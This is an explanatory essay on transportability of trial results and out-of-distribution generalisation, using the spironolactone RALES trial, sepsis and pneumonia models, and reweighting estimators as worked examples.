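# Carrying Results Beyond the Sample: Transportability of Study Findings and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Machine Learning

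## What it means to carry a result beyond the sample

Transportability concerns whether a result holds, with or without correction, in a population outside the one researchers studied. In clinical research, the result is usually the effect of a treatment, which investigators measure in people who join a trial and doctors then rely on when treating people who did not. Machine learning has a closely related problem, out-of-distribution generalisation, which concerns whether a model fitted to data from one source still predicts well on data from another. In both fields, the cases studied differ from the cases of interest in countless ways, and the difficulty is identifying the minority of differences that affect whether the result holds.

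The heart drug spironolactone is a well-documented case. Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality*, reported the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES). The investigators randomly assigned 1,663 patients with severe heart failure, who were already taking an ACE inhibitor, a standard treatment, to 25 mg of spironolactone a day or a placebo. Over an average of 24 months, 46% of the placebo group died, compared with 35% of the spironolactone group, and the investigators stopped the trial early because the drug was working. Serious hyperkalaemia, a dangerous excess of potassium in the blood that spironolactone and ACE inhibitors can cause together, was rare in both groups.

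Doctors in Ontario took up the result quickly. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million residents aged 66 or over. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure, spironolactone prescribing rose from 34 per 1,000 in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001, and admissions for hyperkalaemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000. Juurlink and colleagues estimated 560 excess admissions and 73 excess hospital deaths in 2001 alone, and found no significant fall in deaths from all causes.

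First, the Ontario patients differed from those in RALES. *Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients* (Ko, Juurlink and colleagues, 2006) found a mean age of 75 in Ontario, against 65 in RALES, and half the Ontario patients were women, against 27% in the trial. RALES excluded anyone with blood potassium above 5.0 mmol/L or with creatinine, a marker of failing kidneys, above 2.5 mg/dL, according to *14.1 Heart Failure*, a summary of the trial by the drug's manufacturer, Pfizer. In Ontario, 18% of the patients who left hospital on spironolactone had exceeded that potassium limit during their stay, and 23% went home with potassium supplements as well.

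Prediction models have the same problem. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, trained a neural network on intensive-care records from one Swiss centre to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of sepsis above a randomly chosen non-case (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.748 on other patients from the Swiss centre and 0.665 at a centre in the United States. A network of the same design trained on the American centre's own records scored 0.750 there, so the American patients were no harder to predict.

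So the doctor in Ontario and the hospital that buys a sepsis model both need to know which differences between the original cases and their own change the result. Researchers disagree about how to identify those differences, but they use mostly the same terms to describe the problem.

### Samples and populations

The target population is the people, cases or data to which somebody means to apply a result. The study sample is the people who took part. The study population is the hypothetical population that the sample represents, given the study's recruitment and entry rules. Degtiar and Rose (2023), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the example of a doctor reading a cancer trial. Here the target population is the patients who may come to the clinic. If the trial enrolled no African Americans, the study population may contain none either, even if the clinic treats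 many. Dropout narrows the study population further when patients with severe side effects leave a trial, because the remaining data describe people who tolerate the drug.

Even complete data on a population do not settle which population a result is meant to describe. Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, contrasts a presidential election in which every eligible voter votes with a registry of every case of some cancer in a country. The count settles the election, so a margin of error around it would be meaningless. A margin of error around the share of women in the registry makes sense only if someone has other cases in mind, such as next year's or those in a neighbouring country. Alexander reviewed 13 studies that reported such statistical uncertainty for whole populations, and only two mentioned any wider population.

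### Random assignment and random sampling

A study can use chance to select its participants (random sampling) and to choose which of them get the treatment (random assignment). People often confuse the two, perhaps because the word "randomised" is used for both.

Simple random sampling makes every possible group of a given size equally likely to be selected. The sample therefore differs from the population only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be, which lets them use the sample to draw conclusions about the population. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike, except for chance differences, in both measured and unmeasured characteristics. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can conclude that the treatment caused the difference among the people in the study.

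*Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* describes a setting that allows both random sampling and random assignment. Researchers draw names at random from a list of voters, then randomly choose which of those voters get a letter urging them to vote. Medical trials cannot sample at random. Their participants are a convenience sample of patients who meet the criteria, can reach the trial and agree to join, and many of the patients who will eventually take the drug have not yet fallen ill. RALES, for example, had random assignment without random sampling. It is strong evidence that spironolactone saved lives among the people who enrolled, but the randomisation does not strengthen the case that the drug would save lives among anyone else.

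### Validity, and what "the effect" is

A study has internal validity if it estimates the effect without systematic error for the population its sample represents. It has external validity if the effect also holds in another population or context of interest. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) argues that a causal inference without internal validity provides no sound result to extend. The logic is reasonable, but in practice a doctor has to choose between imperfect sources, and Degtiar and Rose note that an unrepresentative trial can be further from the truth about the target population than an observational study, in which researchers record who takes a treatment without assigning it.

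The quantity of interest is usually the average treatment effect. Let Y¹ be the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y⁰ the outcome the same person would have without it. Nobody can observe both, which Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, presents as the fundamental problem of the field. Random assignment gets around this problem for groups, because each arm of a trial stands in for what would have happened to the other. The average treatment effect is the mean difference over a stated population, E[Y¹ − Y⁰]. It can differ between populations even when the treatment and the biology are the same.

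That happens through effect modifiers, the characteristics on which the size of the effect depends. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients with healthy kidneys and causes 5 extra deaths per 100 patients with kidney disease. In a trial where 10% of patients have kidney disease, it prevents

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 deaths per 100.

In a clinic where 70% have kidney disease, the sum is

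0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5,

a slight net harm. The trial made no mistake. Two conditions had to coincide for its average to fail: kidney disease changed the effect, and the share of patients with kidney disease differed between trial and clinic. Without either one the trial's figure would have carried over intact. The ten-year age gap between RALES and Ontario is therefore no objection to using the trial until someone has reason to think that age, or something that comes with age, alters what the drug does.

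Bulbulia points out that whether a characteristic modifies an effect also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. A drug that cuts everyone's risk of death by 30% saves 12 lives per 100 people where 40 would have died, and 3 per 100 where 10 would have died. Baseline risk therefore modifies the risk difference but not the risk ratio.

Degtiar and Rose use "generalisability" when the study population is part of the target population, as when researchers extend a regional trial's results to the whole country. They use "transportability" when the study population is at least partly outside the target, as when researchers apply one county's results to another. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, however, reserves "generalizability" for target populations that match, or fall inside, the group eligible for the trial, which nearly reverses which population contains the other.

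### How to read a causal diagram

Arguments about which differences matter often rest on a causal diagram. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop, since nothing causes its own past. A crude one for spironolactone in everyday practice, written out as text, has these arrows:

```
kidney disease  →  spironolactone
kidney disease  →  blood potassium
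spironolactone  →  blood potassium  →  death
spironolactone  →  heart function   →  death
```

Kidney disease raises potassium and also affects prescribing, because a careful doctor may withhold spironolactone from someone with bad kidneys. Patients on and off the drug would then die at different rates even if it did nothing. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and they usually address it by comparing patients with similar kidney function.

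Blood potassium lies between the drug and death, so it is a mediator. The same remedy would mislead here, because comparing only patients with equal potassium would hide the harm seen in Ontario. Potassium is also a collider, meaning that two arrows point to it, and selecting people by a collider creates associations that were not there before. Even if doctors ignored kidney function when prescribing, a researcher who looked only at patients with high potassium would find that those with healthy kidneys were unusually likely to be taking the drug, since something must have raised their potassium.

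*Causal evidence in health decision making* explains that a missing arrow is also an assumption, that one variable does not cause the other. The sketch above has no arrow directly from kidney disease to death, so it assumes that kidney disease kills people only through potassium or the prescription, which any kidney specialist would reject. Where experts disagree about the arrows, Bulbulia advises publishing several diagrams and running an analysis for each.

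The diagrams also show the difference between random assignment and random sampling. Random assignment deletes every arrow into the treatment, including the one from kidney disease to spironolactone. If the diagram includes a node for "took part in the study", random assignment leaves the arrows into that node in place, and only random sampling would delete them. In RALES, the creatinine limit created such an arrow by design.

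### The same ideas for learned models

Model builders fit a model to training data, often tune its settings on a second portion, and keep back test data to score the final model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, split the patients in their two largest X-ray collections into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, with no patient in more than one part. Deployment data are the cases the model is used on in practice.

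The test score is a guide to performance in deployment only under the assumption that all the cases come independently from a single probability distribution, or are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). The distribution specifies how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. The i.i.d. assumption amounts to random sampling, with future patients drawn from the same population as the test cases. Zech and colleagues called it the underlying premise of using a test set and then checked it. Their model from Mount Sinai Hospital scored 0.802 on held-out Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on patients of the National Institutes of Health. At Indiana University it scored 0.756, but only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, too few to distinguish the drop from chance.

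A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution, P, and the deployment distribution, Q. It has several types, depending on which part of the distribution changes. Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a distribution other than P.

A held-out test score estimates a model's error rate under P. With 10,000 independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time, but this guarantee doesn't cover the error rate under Q. If a model always gets one kind of case wrong and everything else right, and that kind makes up 5% of P, the test error will be about 5%. If the same kind makes up 60% of Q, the error in use will be 60%, and a million more test cases from P would only estimate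 the 5% more precisely. The arithmetic is the same as in the kidney example, with error rates in place of treatment effects.

Models vary widely in how well they perform on data from new places. *NeuroPlast* reports a skin-cancer classifier trained on images from Vienna. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% on Vienna images to 65.2% on images from Barcelona, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. By contrast, *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* describes a model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that did about as well at Massachusetts General Hospital, although the transfer in the opposite direction scored significantly lower. An imported model can also be the best one available when local training data is scarce. When Tranchellini and colleagues allowed the American centre only 5% of its own training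 data, the local network scored 0.523, compared with 0.665 for the Swiss network.

Counting the differences between two domains is not very informative either. Tranchellini and colleagues compared 48 clinical measurements across their databases. Between the two American databases, 29 measurements differed significantly on every summary statistic, compared with 18 between the Swiss database and the single-centre American one. Counting only medium or large differences reversed the order, with seven between the American databases and 18 between the same Swiss and American pair. With this many patients, a significance test detects trivial differences, and neither count shows whether a difference matters to the prediction.

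### Four kinds of difference

Degtiar and Rose sort the differences between study and use into people, setting, treatment and outcome measure. The spironolactone story has all four.

The people were older and had worse kidneys. The setting seems to have mattered too. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010) studied the Tayside region of Scotland over the same years. Spironolactone use rose steeply there as well, but there were still only a handful of admissions for hyperkalaemia. Blood tests for potassium among patients on the drug had doubled, from 5,246 in the first half of 1999 to 10,534 in the second half of 2001. RALES had tested patients every four weeks for the first 12 weeks and every three months for the rest of the year. Wei and colleagues attribute the low number of admissions in Tayside to monitoring. They are probably right, though they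 studied one region, did not adjust for other risk factors, and started out believing that Tayside managed the drug better than Canada.

The treatment differed in dose, as RALES assigned 25 mg a day while about a quarter of Tayside's heart failure patients took more than 50 mg. The outcome measures also differed. The trial followed each patient for about two years and counted deaths, whereas the Ontario researchers used yearly admission records. Differences in measurement can also cause a model to make errors. In the sepsis data, one type of white blood cell ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, possibly because the laboratories reported it differently.

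Most formal methods for carrying results across, such as reweighting the study sample to resemble the target, deal only with differences in people. They assume that patients in both places get the same version of the treatment, that staff measure the outcome in the same way, and that being in a study does not itself change the effect. An analyst in 1999 could have matched the RALES sample to Ontario on age, sex and kidney function, but would still have missed any of the extra admissions that came from doctors ordering too few blood tests.

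## Deciding which differences are relevant

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought that knowledge begins when people separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. For him, a fact is relevant if a generalisation has to mention it to be true. His example is making fire by rubbing wood (*The Rise of Scientific Philosophy*, 1951, quoted in part in Today in Science History's *Hans Reichenbach Quotes*). A person who has managed it a few times concludes that rubbing wood in this way always produces fire. This is false unless the person adds that the wood must be dry, but there is no need to mention the wood's shape, which makes no difference.

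### The case against representative samples

In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) used Reichenbach's passage to attack a common belief among epidemiologists that a good study needs participants who resemble the general population. Two advisers to the US National Children's Study held this belief strongly enough to resign when a design change threatened the study's representativeness.

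On this argument, whether a sample needs to resemble a population depends on what the study is for. A pollster wants to describe one population at one time, so the sample should resemble it. A scientist wants to know how nature works, which isn't a fact about any one population, and needs a comparison in which as little as possible varies except the cause under study. This is why immunologists deliberately choose hamsters that are nothing like a cross-section of hamsters. *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (Rothman, 2014) describes generalising as a later step, in which scientists make "informed guesses" from a valid study rather than calculating as a pollster would.

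Rothman's example is Doll and Hill's study of smoking and death among male British doctors. The doctors differed from other smokers in sex, social class, nationality and much else. People were still right to apply the result to other smokers, because nobody had a good reason to think that being a doctor changes how smoke affects the lungs.

Rothman also considers effects that may vary, for instance with age. Studying such an effect does require a range of ages, but a representative sample is still a poor way to get it. In an invented example, a trial can enrol 1,000 people, and 10% of patients are over 80. A representative sample would contain 100 people over 80 and 900 younger people. If outcomes vary equally within both groups, enrolling 500 of each would cut the standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects by 40%.

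### The replies

The *International Journal of Epidemiology* published several replies, and most agreed with the main point. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, observed that doctors routinely treat patients based on trials done in other countries many years earlier, and that geneticists apply findings from fruit flies to people. Elwood made an exception for studies that measure how common something is, where representativeness is "critical".

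Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, added a second exception. Most causes produce disease only in combination with other causes, so the size of an effect depends on how common those other causes are, just as the invented drug's average effect depended on the share of patients with kidney disease. An estimate for a particular population therefore has to reflect that population's mix of causes. Nohr and Olsen thought random sampling could be appropriate for this, but warned that the sample soon goes out of date. For example, the National Children's Study aimed to find prenatal causes of adult disease, but by the time the children had grown up, its sample would represent women who were pregnant more than 20 years earlier.

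Richiardi and colleagues agreed that representative samples are usually unnecessary but thought that Rothman and colleagues perhaps went too far in rejecting them on principle. They pointed out that researchers with enough money to study every age group would rarely study one and extrapolate to the rest. Rothman and colleagues replied in *When it comes to scientific inference* (2013) that they had already accepted representative samples for describing a population's health. They preferred deliberate oversampling for studying effects across ages or in groups that researchers have neglected. They defended the same position against Stang and Jöckel in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (2014).

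The journal's editors were the least persuaded, and their objection is the most damaging because it concerns internal validity, which Rothman's whole argument depends on. In a large American cohort of volunteers, heavy drinkers had fewer strokes than expected, although alcohol raises blood pressure and high blood pressure causes strokes. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are probably healthier than most heavy drinkers, whereas moderate drinkers who volunteer may be fairly typical. An unrepresentative sample can therefore create a false association even among the people in it. Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign the treatment after people have enrolled. In observational studies, the size of the bias varies. Nohr and Olsen report that the Danish National Birth Cohort recruited only 60% of the women it invited, but that researchers have so far found only minor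 differences between associations in the cohort and in its source population.

Laboratory animals also support Rothman and colleagues' argument less well than they suggest. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* attributes laboratories' difficulty in reproducing one another's results to small, unrepresentative samples, an argument researchers on rodent behaviour have often made. If all the mice in an experiment have the same genes and housing, the experimenter can't tell whether the result depends on either.

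### What a sample is for

Much of this dispute comes from using "representative" for two purposes. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, distinguish estimating an effect in a particular population from understanding how the effect varies with other factors. Suppose two other factors strengthen a drug's effect but are rare in the target population. A random sample will give the right average effect but include too few people with either factor to show what the factors do. Including plenty of these people will solve that problem but make the average wrong for the target population.

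Estimating a frequency or an average effect requires a representative sample, unless the researcher knows how the relevant factors are distributed in the target population and can correct for them. Testing whether a mechanism exists does not require a representative sample. Doll and Hill could show that smoking kills people by studying only doctors, even though the doctors' death rate would not have been a sound estimate of Britain's.

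Sikorski and colleagues then propose a definition of representativeness that is narrower than resemblance in every respect. A sample represents a target, with respect to the effect of one variable on another, if it meets two conditions:

- The same causal structure holds in both, including the strength of the causal links.
- The other direct causes of the outcome, and the other direct causes of anything on the path from treatment to outcome, have the same distribution in both.

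Everything else may differ, including the effects of the outcome and the more distant causes that act only through the listed ones. This criterion is more useful than "similar" because it tells a researcher what to compare. It is stricter than many purposes require, since a cause of death that is more common in the target but does not change the drug's effect does not bias the estimate. It also assumes the causal structure is known. Sikorski and colleagues themselves describe two structures that fit exactly the same observed statistics, though the treatment influences the outcome in only one of them.

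### Evidence that a difference matters

Alexander notes that the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials and the STROBE guidelines for reporting observational studies both require a discussion of generalisability, but neither explains how to assess it.

Knowledge of biology is often the best place to start. Sikorski and colleagues discuss the side effects in Zimbabwe of efavirenz, an HIV drug that American regulators approved in 1998 after tests in the United States. The body clears efavirenz mainly with a liver enzyme called CYP2B6, and slow-working variants of the enzyme are common in Zimbabwe, so there was a definite reason to expect side effects there. A mechanism shows that a difference can matter, but rarely how much, or whether something else will cancel it out, as frequent blood tests seem to have done for spironolactone in Tayside.

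A trial's subgroups seem to offer more direct evidence. Rothman discusses the TREAT trial, which gave darbepoetin alfa, an anaemia drug, or a placebo to 4,038 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. Among patients with no history of stroke, 2% had a stroke on placebo and 4% on the drug. Among those with a history of stroke, 4% had one on placebo and 12% on the drug. The drug therefore added 2 strokes per 100 patients in the first group and 8 in the second. The TREAT investigators dismissed the contrast because a test for it in their regression model was not statistically significant. Rothman rightly objects that this is no reason to believe the effects are equal, though it is no reason to believe they are different either. The model also compared odds ratios, which were about 2.0 and 3.3 and so differed much less than the risk increases of 2 and 8 per 100.

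Results can also differ between subgroups by chance, especially when investigators look at many subgroups. ISIS-2 (1988), a trial of aspirin after suspected heart attacks, found a clear benefit overall but a slight apparent harm among patients born under Gemini or Libra, which the investigators published as a warning about subgroup analyses. Even a real difference may be due to something other than the characteristic that defines the subgroups. In TREAT, a history of stroke was not randomly assigned, and the patients who had one may also have been older or sicker.

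Researchers can instead repeat a study in groups that differ on purpose. If the result holds across large differences in age, diet and income, those differences probably don't matter much. But the studies may all share the same error. Observational studies from several times and places found that people with more vitamin C in their blood had less heart disease. The Heart Protection Study (2002) then randomly assigned 20,536 people at high risk to antioxidant vitamins, including vitamin C, or placebo, and the vitamins did not prevent heart disease. The earlier studies probably all found the link because, in each of them, people with high vitamin C levels were better off and healthier.

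Disagreement between studies is also hard to interpret. Cohort studies found less coronary heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause, but two randomised trials then found either no benefit or an increased risk. Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the cohort data, restricting the comparison to new users of hormones, and found that differences in age and time since menopause could explain the whole discrepancy. Rothman prefers this explanation to the common conclusion that the cohort studies were wrong. The reanalysis makes both characteristics good candidates for relevance, but it doesn't prove that they are relevant, because the original studies also differed in design.

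### Relevance depends on the measure of effect

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 20% to 10% in a trial, and a doctor's patients have an untreated risk of 12%. To apply the result to them, the doctor has to assume that some measure of the drug's effect stays constant. One candidate is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a heart attack with and without the drug, where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. Another is the survival ratio, which compares the shares of people who don't have a heart attack.

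| What stays constant | Value in the trial | Predicted risk on the drug | Heart attacks prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 10/20 = 0.5 | 6% | 6 |
| Odds ratio | (10/90)/(20/80) = 0.44 | 5.7% | 6.3 |
| Risk difference | 10 − 20 = −10 points | 2% | 10 |
| Survival ratio | 90/80 = 1.125 | 1% | 11 |

If the drug also caused an equally serious side effect in 8 out of 100 patients, the doctor should withhold it based on the first two rows but prescribe it based on the last two. The risk difference cannot be the same everywhere, because patients with an untreated risk of 8% would then have a treated risk of minus 2%.

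The trial and the clinic differ only in baseline risk here. That difference is irrelevant to whichever measure stays constant but changes the other three.

The risk ratio is the usual choice in practice. Huitfeldt (2022) notes in *Mindel C. Sheps* that the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, both standard manuals for evaluating medical evidence, tell clinicians to multiply a patient's baseline risk by the relative risk. But there are two relative risks, one for having the event and one for avoiding it, and in the table they give predictions of 6% and 1%. In 1958 Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed using the ordinary risk ratio for treatments that reduce risk and the survival ratio for treatments that increase it.

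### Whether mechanism can settle the measure

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, defend Sheps's rule by asking how a treatment produces its effect. They use penicillin, which can cause anaphylaxis, a violent allergic reaction. Let b be the share of people whose bodies will react this way to the drug. Suppose b is the same in two populations and unrelated to a person's other risks of anaphylaxis, and that penicillin never prevents a reaction. A treated person then escapes only by escaping the background risk and also not being allergic to the drug, so

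1 − (risk with penicillin) = (1 − risk without it) × (1 − b).

The survival ratio is 1 − b in both populations, however much their background risks differ.

The same reasoning can separate the rows of the table. Suppose half of all patients have some trait that lets the heart drug protect them completely, and that the trait is equally common everywhere and unrelated to their other risks. The drug then prevents half of all heart attacks wherever doctors use it, and the answer is 6%. Now suppose instead that the drug blocks one particular cause of heart attacks, which strikes one person in nine in both places, and does nothing about the others. In the trial, the other causes account for the 10% risk that remains on treatment. In the clinic they must account for only 1%, because

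1 − (0.99 × 8/9) = 0.12,

and the answer is 1%. Both stories fit the trial perfectly.

Selection diagrams are causal diagrams with extra nodes marking what may differ between two populations. Huitfeldt and co-authors also doubted that these diagrams were much help with problems of this kind. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) explains that an analyst using such a diagram must include every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the populations. If some of those causes are unmeasured, the diagram may rule out a transfer that common sense would allow. In *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Pearl (2019) quoted their worry that the diagrams might be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" and disagreed.

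Cinelli and Pearl (2020) give the full reply, using an example from Huitfeldt. Los Angeles runs a trial of Russian roulette in which 17.5% of the players die, compared with 1% of the people who don't play. New York has a background death rate of 5% over the same period, and its mayor wants to know what share of people would die if everyone had to play. Assuming that the risk ratio is the same in both cities gives an absurd 87.5%. A simple diagram that shows only that the causes of death differ between the cities gives no answer.

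Cinelli and Pearl add what everyone knows about the game. A player dies from poor health or from the bullet, either is enough, and the two are independent. The cities differ in health but use the same revolvers. Among people who would otherwise have lived, the game kills

(17.5% − 1%) / 99% = 1/6,

as it should with one bullet in six chambers. The New York death rate would be 5% + (1/6 × 95%) = 20.8%. This is the answer that a constant survival ratio gives, and Cinelli and Pearl show that a more detailed diagram, combined with the rule that either cause is enough, leads to it.

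The two sides therefore agree on the arithmetic and on most of the substance. Knowledge of mechanism can settle which measure is stable if it is detailed enough. They differ on whether to express that knowledge in a diagram. I think Cinelli and Pearl's approach is better, but only in that their notation makes each assumption easy to find and question.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the treatment never has the opposite effect in anyone. It holds for a bullet, which doesn't save lives, but a drug that prevents most heart attacks may cause a few. Cinelli and Pearl derive limits for such cases. Under their other assumptions, the clinic's risk on the heart drug could be anywhere from 6%, if the drug harms nobody, to 11%, if it saves everyone who would have had a heart attack and causes one in an eighth of the rest. At 11% the drug would hardly be worth taking. *Risk ratio, odds ratio,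 risk difference* (2023) describes Cinelli and Pearl's position as equivalent to assuming that the effect runs in one direction only and that every effect modifier has the same distribution in both populations, though nobody knows whether either is true for most drugs.

### Why past data cannot fix relevance alone

The heart drug trial produced two numbers, 20% and 10%, and all four measures in the table fit them exactly. Enrolling more patients of the same kind would make the numbers more precise but would not help us choose between the measures. Two philosophers have given different accounts of why data leave this kind of choice open.

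Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds dug up after the date will be blue.

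Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". The same puzzle arises in medicine. Trial results that fit "the drug halves the risk" also fit "the drug halves the risk in people who join trials and does nothing for anyone else". In machine learning, when two features predict the outcome equally well in the training data, those data can't settle which feature a model should rely on.

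Goodman argued that people rightly prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many past predictions. His account describes scientific habits well but gives little reason to trust them. For example, the risk ratio is entrenched in medicine, but that doesn't make it the stable measure for any particular drug.

John Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that no general rule separates good inductions from bad ones, and that whether an induction is good depends on facts about its subject. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, but a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C don't justify the same conclusion about all wax. The two inferences have the same form, but samples of an element such as bismuth generally share their physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

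On Norton's view, the doctor with the heart drug should find out how this drug prevents heart attacks instead of looking for a measure that is correct in general. Critics object that the local facts also need evidence, which rests on further inductions, so the justification either never ends or is circular. Norton accepts that inductions support one another in this way but denies that the regress is vicious. The objection matters less to the doctor, who can usually use facts that others have established on separate evidence, such as how the kidneys remove potassium from the blood.

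## Reweighting a trial to match a target population

Once an analyst has decided which characteristics change a treatment's effect, correcting a trial for them can be as simple as taking a weighted average. The analyst needs each trial participant's characteristics, treatment and outcome, but only the characteristics of a sample of people from the target population. Nobody in that sample needs to have received the treatment, so the correction is possible even before a drug goes on sale.

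In an invented trial, 500 people receive a new drug and 500 receive a placebo. The outcome is a score out of 100, where higher is better. Only age changes the drug's effect.

| | Share of trial | Share of target | Mean score on drug | Mean score on placebo | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 30% | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Older | 20% | 70% | 42 | 40 | 2 |

The average benefit in the trial is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. In the target population it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points, so the trial average is nearly double what the target population would get. With a dozen characteristics instead of one, the analyst needs statistical models to do the same calculation.

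### The five conditions

Let X stand for the characteristics that researchers measured before treatment (the covariates), A for the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for the placebo) and Y for the outcome. S is 1 for trial participants and 0 for people in the target population, who did not take part. Yᵃ is the outcome a person would have on treatment a. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, give five conditions that together allow an analyst to work out the target's average outcome on each treatment, E[Yᵃ | S = 0]:

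1. Consistency: anyone who received treatment a had the outcome Yᵃ.
2. Exchangeability within the trial: among participants with the same X, those who got treatment a would do as well on it, on average, as all such participants would. In symbols, E[Yᵃ | X, S = 1, A = a] = E[Yᵃ | X, S = 1].
3. Positivity of treatment: every kind of participant had some chance of getting each treatment, so Pr[A = a | X, S = 1] > 0.
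4. Exchangeability between trial and target: among people with the same X, participants and non-participants would have the same average outcome on each treatment, so E[Yᵃ | X, S = 1] = E[Yᵃ | X, S = 0].
5. Positivity of participation, or overlap: every kind of person in the target had some chance of being in the trial, so Pr[S = 1 | X] > 0.

Random assignment ensures exchangeability within the trial and positivity of treatment. Dahabreh and colleagues also expect consistency to hold in trials of well-defined treatments. But writing Yᵃ without S assumes that taking part affects people only through the treatment they get, and that the treatment is the same everywhere. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) note in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* that trials of obesity surgery often use only teams from hospitals that do many such operations, where results appear to be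 better. A gastric bypass in the trial may then be a different treatment from one in an ordinary hospital, and randomisation within the trial doesn't remove that difference.

In principle, analysts can check positivity of participation by looking in the data for trial participants who resemble each kind of person in the target population. This gets harder as the number of covariates grows. Twenty yes-or-no covariates have more than a million possible combinations, so a trial of 1,000 people leaves nearly all of them empty.

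Analysts cannot test exchangeability between trial and target, because they lack the outcomes of people outside the trial on each treatment. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) describes it as often a strong assumption that has to rest on knowledge of the subject. Degtiar and Rose explain that researchers must have measured every effect modifier that differs between the study and the target. A weaker version is enough to estimate only the average effect. If participants are healthier than other people of the same age but gain just as much from the drug, the predicted scores on drug and placebo will both be too high, but the difference between them will be right.

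These two conditions about the target trade off against each other, because each extra covariate makes exchangeability more believable but also makes it more likely that some kind of person in the target has no counterpart in the trial.

### Three estimators

One method is to model the outcome. The analyst uses the trial to fit a model gₐ(X) that predicts the outcome on treatment a, applies it to each of the n₀ people in the target sample, and averages the predictions:

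μ(a) = (1/n₀) × Σ gₐ(X), summing over the target sample.

Suppose the target sample has 1,000 people, 300 younger and 700 older. The predicted average is (300 × 60 + 700 × 42)/1,000 = 47.4 on the drug and (300 × 50 + 700 × 40)/1,000 = 43 on the placebo, a difference of 4.4. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend fitting a separate model in each arm of the trial, so that the estimated effect can vary with every covariate.

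The second method, inverse odds weighting, makes the trial resemble the target. The analyst pools the trial and target samples and, usually with logistic regression, estimates p(X), the probability that a person in the pooled data with covariates X is a trial participant. Each trial participant gets the weight (1 − p(X))/p(X), the inverse of the odds of being in the trial. In the example, the pooled data contain 800 younger people from the trial and 300 from the target, so a younger participant's weight is 300/800 = 0.375. An older participant's weight is 700/200 = 3.5. Machine learning uses nearly the same ratio, called an importance weight.

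The full weight also divides by eₐ(X), the probability of being assigned treatment a, which is one half for everyone here. The estimate is a weighted average over the participants who got treatment a:

μ(a) = Σ wY / Σ w, where w = (1 − p(X)) / (p(X) × eₐ(X)).

For the 400 younger and 100 older people on the drug, this gives (400 × 0.75 × 60 + 100 × 7 × 42)/(400 × 0.75 + 100 × 7) = 47.4, the same as before. The calculation needs a correct model of who joins the trial, which outcome modelling does not, but it needs no model of how age affects the score.

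The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

μ(a) = (1/n₀) × [Σ gₐ(X) over the target sample + Σ w(Y − gₐ(X)) over participants on treatment a].

The first sum is outcome modelling again. The second adds up the outcome model's errors in the trial, weighted so that the trial resembles the target population, to estimate how far off the model's predictions are in that population.

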